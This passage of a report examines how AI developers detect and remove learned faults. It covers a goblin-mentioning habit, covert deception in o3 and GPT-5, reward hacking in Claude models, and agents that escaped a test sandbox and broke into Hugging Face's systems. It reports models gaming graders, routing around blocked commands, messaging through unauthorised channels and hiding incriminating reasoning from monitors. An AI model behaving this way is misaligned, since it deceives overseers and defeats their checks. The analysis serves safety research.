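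The Nerdy prompt was used for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in its other responses. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. In the two-answer model, an equal proportional rise in a rare behaviour means an equal rise in θ, so the training seems to have carried over almost completely to ordinary prompts.

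The habit also passed into later training data. OpenAI reuses answers that models write during RL as examples for SFT, and some of those answers mentioned goblins. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned them. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared more often than expected.

This loop would not necessarily amplify the habit, because training a model on a fair sample of its own answers leaves its behaviour unchanged on average. Goblins would become more common only if developers or graders tended to choose answers that mention them for reuse. Without such a preference, the loop would only sustain the habit, but removing the reward would still not be enough to end it, because the reused answers would keep teaching it.

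OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less because the personality's prompt was no longer in use. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

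GPT-5.5's training data still contained the goblins, so the model is not proof that the habit outlasted its incentive. A model trained entirely after the repair would be a better test, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for one. Even that model could not show which change mattered, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

### Training against deception

A repair is harder to check when the fault is deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) points out that a model that has stopped deceiving people can look the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI attributes such behaviour broadly to training that makes models trade off competing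 objectives, but it did not identify a particular reward to remove.

OpenAI gave two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, extra training in applying a set of written principles before they acted. The principles forbid covert actions and require the model to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't comply with them. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

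The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them less common.

Some of the improvement is probably real, rather than a result of o3 suspecting tests more often. As a rough calculation, if o3 never acts covertly when it suspects a test, and the training changed only how often it suspects one, the share of trials in which it suspected nothing would have had to fall from, say, 60% to below 2% to produce the whole improvement. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

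In conversations more like ordinary use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this directly with the other results because they were measured differently, and it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

OpenAI says that o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, and that models can learn such deception in reinforcement learning because fooling an unreliable grader earns a high reward. When training the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, some with broken tools and others missing a necessary input such as an image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

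| Where OpenAI looked for deception | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

The biggest improvements came on tests that closely resembled the training tasks. The last row shows the share of responses that an automated monitor flagged after reading the model's reasoning. On a separate test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases, so the true rates are uncertain. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also reports that GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 but still sometimes gave auditors false measurements or broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

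### Reward hacking across generations

System cards also report how often models cheat on tasks that they can't complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for it and for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

| Impossible task | Instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
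| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in every case, but the difference was largest when the prompt told the models not to hack. On coding tasks, its rate was 17% lower without the instruction and 47% lower with it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from following the instruction better, with a smaller change in default behaviour. That still helps developers who can control the prompt. By contrast, a model in a 2025 test by the evaluator METR hacked in 80% of attempts whether or not the prompt told it not to cheat.

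Results from other tests are less encouraging. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test, far above its rate on Anthropic's impossible problems. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

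Task difficulty also matters. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. This is expected if some models are honest mainly when honest work succeeds, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. A developer who measures hacking only on easy tasks could therefore think it had been trained out when the tasks were just easier.

Comparing rates across system cards is risky. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a summary of 13 Anthropic model cards, describes the practice of using the best current model to monitor the next one's RL training. A better monitor can find more hacking even when the true rate has fallen. Published figures can also be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected its figures for a test of impossible coding tasks in the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card.

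Overall scores can hide changes in particular behaviours. Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5, but noted that some kinds of misbehaviour had increased.

Developers credit several remedies with reducing hacking. One is to make tasks harder to exploit, though the model may simply look for another way to cheat. When Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub commands that let coding agents cheat, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. Anthropic recommends inoculation prompting as one safeguard among several. Qwen's team found that penalising signs of hacking during training reduced it but did not eliminate it. Rogero cites OpenAI research showing that penalising models for what they write in their reasoning can teach them to hide the hacking and continue it.

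### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links its behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this. Agents also began passing messages through unauthorised channels. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that had rewarded authorised teamwork.

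OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the model's weights. It paused RL on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold into late August. It expanded alignment training for other models, rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It was also building training environments to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions.

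OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists further changes, including more safety material in pretraining and better filtering of AI-written data that could pass on misbehaviour. The company also planned thresholds for deciding whether to contain a misbehaving model at once, correct it during training or wait for the next training run. These steps mostly aim to prevent the fault in future models. They don't show how the behaviour of the model that caused the break-in changed after a repair.

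OpenAI did measure the effect of running models with the system prompt and surrounding software used in its products, which involves no training. On the same cybersecurity test, this could reduce their tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. That is a larger reduction than the thirtyfold one from training o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, although the tests are quite different. A model can therefore have a very low rate of misbehaviour even though its weights still allow a high one.

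Changing the prompt is often the quickest fix. OpenAI did this to reduce both flattery and talk of goblins, and Anthropic did it when Claude Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt largely fixed the problem in Anthropic's own app while the company worked on a training fix for future models. Some faults don't require retraining. OpenAI reported that a testing partner had misconfigured a test environment, which let models reach the internet, and its account focuses on making such environments more secure.

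In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both models were tested on the same tasks, which avoids the problem of comparing results from different system cards. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

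Apollo Research told OpenAI that Astra recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, according to Transformer, a news site about AI. Apollo had been cautious about its results on earlier models for the same reason. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether OpenAI could have corrected Sol's reward hacking in the less than two months between the releases. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that some of Astra's training stopped for two weeks after the break-in while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI says many of its methods were in development well before the incident, which makes the timing less suspicious, since the methods might have been ready for Astra but not for Sol. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how each model was trained.

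### Why a better successor is weak evidence of reversal

Most of these comparisons involve two different models. If GPT-5 started from newly pretrained weights, it never went through o3's training. Its lower rate of deception would then show that OpenAI had avoided teaching the fault again, but not how hard the fault was to remove from o3.

Faults from earlier models can still reach a new model through training data, as the goblins did, or through an older model that grades its answers. A fault may then persist across generations even if each model would lose it easily once the data and the grader were clean. Experiments on a single set of weights would miss this persistence because it would come from the developer's whole training process.

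A new release also changes many things at once. OpenAI's improvements to Astra ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in RL, and any of them could be responsible if misbehaviour falls. When misbehaviour rises, the old fault may have returned or the new training may have taught a similar one. Either could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently less than a year after OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to cheat less. The incentive had probably never gone away, because RL with imperfect graders kept rewarding cheating.

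Developers also choose which models to release. Suppose a company tries five repairs that each leave a true fault rate of 5%, tests each on 200 prompts and releases the model with the lowest measured rate. That rate will typically be about 3%, so the company will overstate how well the repair worked.

OpenAI avoided some of these problems when it trained o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, because it compared each model before and after that training. But it trained against the behaviour directly, so the results can't show whether covert actions would have declined once whatever encouraged them was gone.

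In May 2025, OpenAI had a flattering version of GPT-4o and a more balanced one, and had identified a reward that probably contributed to the difference. It could have run a convergence test, like the one ecologists use, on this widely used model by training both versions further with the same corrected reward and comparing their behaviour.

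## Choosing and testing a remedy

A developer that discovers a learned fault can continue training the model, go back to an earlier checkpoint or train a new model from scratch. In each case, it also has to fix whatever caused the fault, or the model may learn it again. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it traced the goblin habit to its source, so the new model picked up the habit too.

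| Remedy | What it needs | Cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward and train on | A model that still behaves well sometimes, and a reward that favours it for doing so | Further RL, possibly more than taught the fault | The fault itself, if the model no longer tries anything else; faster relearning |
| Train against the fault | Good example answers, or a judge that recognises the fault | Usually the lowest | Misbehaviour on unusual prompts; faster relearning |
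| Roll back and repeat the later training | A clean checkpoint, the later training data and a corrected reward | All the training since that checkpoint | Nothing from the faulty period, if the checkpoint is early enough |
| Distil into a fresh network | A well-repaired model to copy, and a great deal of text | Close to training from scratch | Whatever the copied model still does wrong |
| Retrain from the start | Knowledge of what caused the fault | The highest | Nothing in the weights, but the fault returns if its cause is still in the data or the reward |

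### When correcting the reward is not enough

Correcting the reward is convenient because developers often plan more RL anyway. Beigi and colleagues closed two-thirds of the gap between proxy and true reward this way. But it should be expected to fail in any of these cases:

- The model almost never behaves well, so RL has nothing good to reinforce.
- Honest attempts fail because the tasks are too hard.
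- The corrected grader still gives the hack as much reward as honest work.
- A KL penalty pulls the model towards a checkpoint that already had the fault.
- The fault appears only on prompts that the RL tasks don't resemble.

The developer can check for most of these before a training run by having the grader score known hacks and honest answers, and by sampling the model on the RL tasks. If none of 3,000 sampled answers is honest, the true share of honest answers is probably below 0.1%, and the model needs SFT on good answers before RL.

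### The case for simple retraining

A small amount of direct training reduces many faults. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o on the main test, and OpenAI's training against covert actions made them about thirty times less frequent in o3. Ordinary tests often show when simple retraining has failed, as they did with the smaller GPT-4.1 models that stayed harmful after relearning their trivia.

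Suppose retraining and testing a model costs 3 units, and rolling it back and repeating its later training costs 100. Trying retraining first saves money on average if it works more than 3% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the tests catch every failed repair. If half of all repairs fail and the tests miss a tenth of the failures, about 9% of the models that pass still have the fault. That rate may be acceptable for a habit of mentioning goblins, but not for sabotage. If the fault is dangerous, a developer that has a clean checkpoint should use it even if the retrained model passes the tests.

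SFT is the natural first step, with examples from the subject where the model learned the fault and from other subjects where the fault appears. RL can then make the repair last longer, though it did so for only one of the two models in He and colleagues' emergent misalignment experiments. PEARL, their method of training a model to recover from bad openings, is worth the extra computing if the developer has a reliable judge and expects to train the model further.

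### Rolling back when nobody knows when the fault began

Rolling a model back to an earlier checkpoint removes all effects of the faulty training, because the restored weights predate it. OpenAI did this to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer that wants to keep improvements made after the checkpoint has to repeat the training that produced them with the corrected reward.

Returning to a checkpoint from before the faulty reward or data entered training is safer than returning to the latest one that passes the tests, which may already be affected. Huang, Chen and Dong found that most of the lasting effect in their experiments appeared within the first 128 training steps, and Wang's team found internal signs of misalignment in models that still behaved well.

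If the developer doesn't know when the fault appeared, it can search the saved checkpoints by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests. Telling a 5% fault rate from a 1% rate takes about 280 answers per checkpoint, or roughly 1,700 in all, with a one-in-five chance of missing the difference at any one checkpoint. Halving assumes that the fault appeared once and stayed. Hacking disappeared and came back in some of the UK AI Security Institute's runs, so the developer should also test a few checkpoints spread across training.

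Finding the date narrows the search for the cause. To trace the goblins to a reward, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that mentioned the creatures with other answers to the same RL tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has a more general method. It measures how two checkpoints' internal activity differs on prompts they answer differently, then uses the result to look for the training data responsible. Goodfire's example compares OLMo 2 7B, an open model, just before and just after DPO.

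Sometimes no checkpoint is free of the fault. GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints on 26% of questions before He and Jiang's team trained it to do so. A fault may also come from pretraining text or from training on an older model's answers. In these cases, the developer has to train against the fault or start with new weights.

### Keeping skills learned alongside the fault

Rollback would discard any useful skills the model learned in the same training as the fault, so the developer should first measure those skills on tasks the model can't cheat on. In the experiment by Deng, Huang and colleagues, the model's score on clean problems peaked early, then fell to zero as training on the loophole continued. Rolling back to the peak would have restored ability, though the model might already have started some of the hacking by then.

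If the skills are real, the most reliable way to keep them is to repeat the training with a corrected reward. Training against the fault while mixing in the model's own good answers to ordinary questions takes less compute, and it largely preserved ability when de la Fuente and Conmy tried it.

The developer could also have the faulty model write answers, filter out those that contain hacks and train an earlier checkpoint on the rest. The filter has to catch nearly every hack. If 30% of the answers contain a hack and the filter catches 95% of those, about 2.1% of the remaining answers are still hacks. In Khalifa's experiment, a share of about 1.2% was enough for later RL to produce hacking on more than 96% of problems. Catching 98% would reduce the share to about 0.8%, but nobody has established a safe level. Khalifa's team left the loophole open during RL, so closing it before RL would make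 a few missed hacks much less dangerous.

### Starting with new weights

Distillation suits a fault that retraining suppresses well but that would return quickly if the incentive came back. The first repair has to be good, which is why distillation helped less when that repair was RMU in the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues. RMU left the model 62% accurate on the problems it was meant to still solve and 6.8% on those it was meant to unlearn, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method.

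Distillation needs much less labelling than filtering all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of their pretraining data for the first repair, then used unlabelled text to distil the repaired model. Developers also distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and a developer already planning to do this can repair the large model first at little extra cost.

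Partly erasing the old weights takes less compute than starting with random ones, but there is no standard amount to erase. In Lee's language experiments, erasing 20% noticeably slowed relearning, while the arithmetic experiments needed at least 55%. Lee's team did not test either form of distillation on cheating or flattery.

Retraining from scratch makes sense mainly when the cause is in the pretraining data, or when the fault is so dangerous that no trace is acceptable and no clean checkpoint exists. It takes the longest, and the faulty model may have to stay out of use until retraining is finished.

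### Four comparisons for the repaired model

The tests need a control model that never had the fault but otherwise had the same training, including the corrective examples. A full control is hard to justify for a large model, because anyone who could afford to train one could release it instead of the repaired model. A practical substitute is to give the same corrective training to a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared, or to reproduce both the fault and the repair in a smaller model.

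| Test | Comparison | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | The model before it learned the fault, and the control | The repaired model misbehaves more often |
| Prompts resembling the bad training data | The control on the same prompts | The repaired model's rate rises more on these prompts than the control's does |
| Both kinds of prompt after further benign training | The control after the same benign training | The fault increases more in the repaired model |
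| Retraining on the fault | The control, with the same bad data and settings | The repaired model learns the fault in fewer steps |

For the second test, the developer should write prompts that match the bad data's subject, format, system prompt and tools, both one at a time and in combination. Dubiński and colleagues brought misalignment back with a prompt that only asked the model to format its answers as a Python string. If the developer used inoculation prompting, the test should include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite.

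The benign training should resemble what the developer plans to do next. In earlier experiments, SFT on ordinary questions erased much of the planted cheating, while benign DPO left it in place or strengthened it. A model that will go through more RL should therefore be tested with RL. Testing at several points during training would also catch a fault that fades and then returns.

The developer should also check that the repair has not damaged the model's general ability.

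The developer should write the final test prompts before starting the repair and use them only once. Suppose a test wrongly passes a faulty model one time in ten. If the developer tests five unsuccessful repairs, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes, assuming the errors are independent.

### How many answers to sample

If a fault occurs in a share p of answers, the chance that n independent answers contain no example of it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must be no more than 0.05, so

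n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured under the coding prompt, the right-hand side is 729.2, which rounds up to 730 answers.

| Fault rate | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.41% | 730 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a test of 730 answers finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 0.41%. At a million answers a day on similar prompts, that would be about 4,100 bad answers daily.

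The number of different prompts matters as much as the number of answers. Suppose only one prompt in 100 brings out the fault, and the model misbehaves on 41% of its answers to such prompts, so the overall rate is again 0.41%. Asking 730 different prompts once each gives a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but asking 73 prompts ten times each gives only a 52% chance. In the GPT-4o experiment, a test that left out two of the eight questions might have found no misalignment under the coding prompt.

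The test also has to allow for the judge's errors. At a fault rate of 0.41%, a sample of 730 should contain about three bad answers. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers would add nearly four false alarms, so a person needs to check every answer it flags. If the judge also misses a fifth of the bad answers, the sample has to grow to about 910 to compensate.

Measuring a prompt gap takes many more answers than finding a single case. The developer needs about 4,200 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.41% and 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level.

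### Measuring relearning safely

In the relearning test, the developer trains copies of the repaired model and the control on the bad data and counts the steps until each reaches a chosen fault rate. The result can depend on the learning rate, so Lee and colleagues try several and report the fastest relearning. The developer needs to run the same search for the control. The developer also needs to use several random seeds, because a twofold difference between single runs could be chance.

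How much fast relearning matters depends on what will happen to the model. If the company keeps the weights private and never trains the model again, the model's behaviour on unusual prompts matters more than fast relearning. If the weights will be public, or if the model is about to go through RL with a grader that may have other loopholes, fast relearning is a good reason to choose rollback or new weights.

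These tests belong in a contained research setting because they deliberately recreate the fault, possibly in a model that can run code or use the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) recommends sandboxes for models during research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, with network controls meant to stop one breach from opening a route to the internet.

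The developer must also keep the retrained copies out of products and their answers out of later training data, where the goblins ended up. After the test, it can delete the copies and keep the measurements. If the fault is dangerous, it should also restrict access to the training examples that brought the behaviour back, because someone else could use them to do the same.

### What safety frameworks and the law require

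Developers' frameworks are more specific about assessing and reporting a fault than about removing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' behaviour and how well its safeguards work. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that go well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The "corrective action" promised in the policy is for breaches of the policy itself. The rules for risk reports neither require Anthropic to retrain a faulty model nor specify what tests a repaired one must pass.

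OpenAI said in August 2026 that when its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies to RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

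OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the following month, describes a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI released it with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put it into practice. After a repair, the four comparisons would be useful evidence in such a case.

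California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the law, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Flattery or cheating on coding tests would probably not count unless it led to something much worse.

These provisions do not prescribe a remedy for a learned fault, but SB 53 imposes financial penalties on developers that break the commitments in their own frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to test repaired models for dangerous faults before release could therefore face a penalty for skipping the test.
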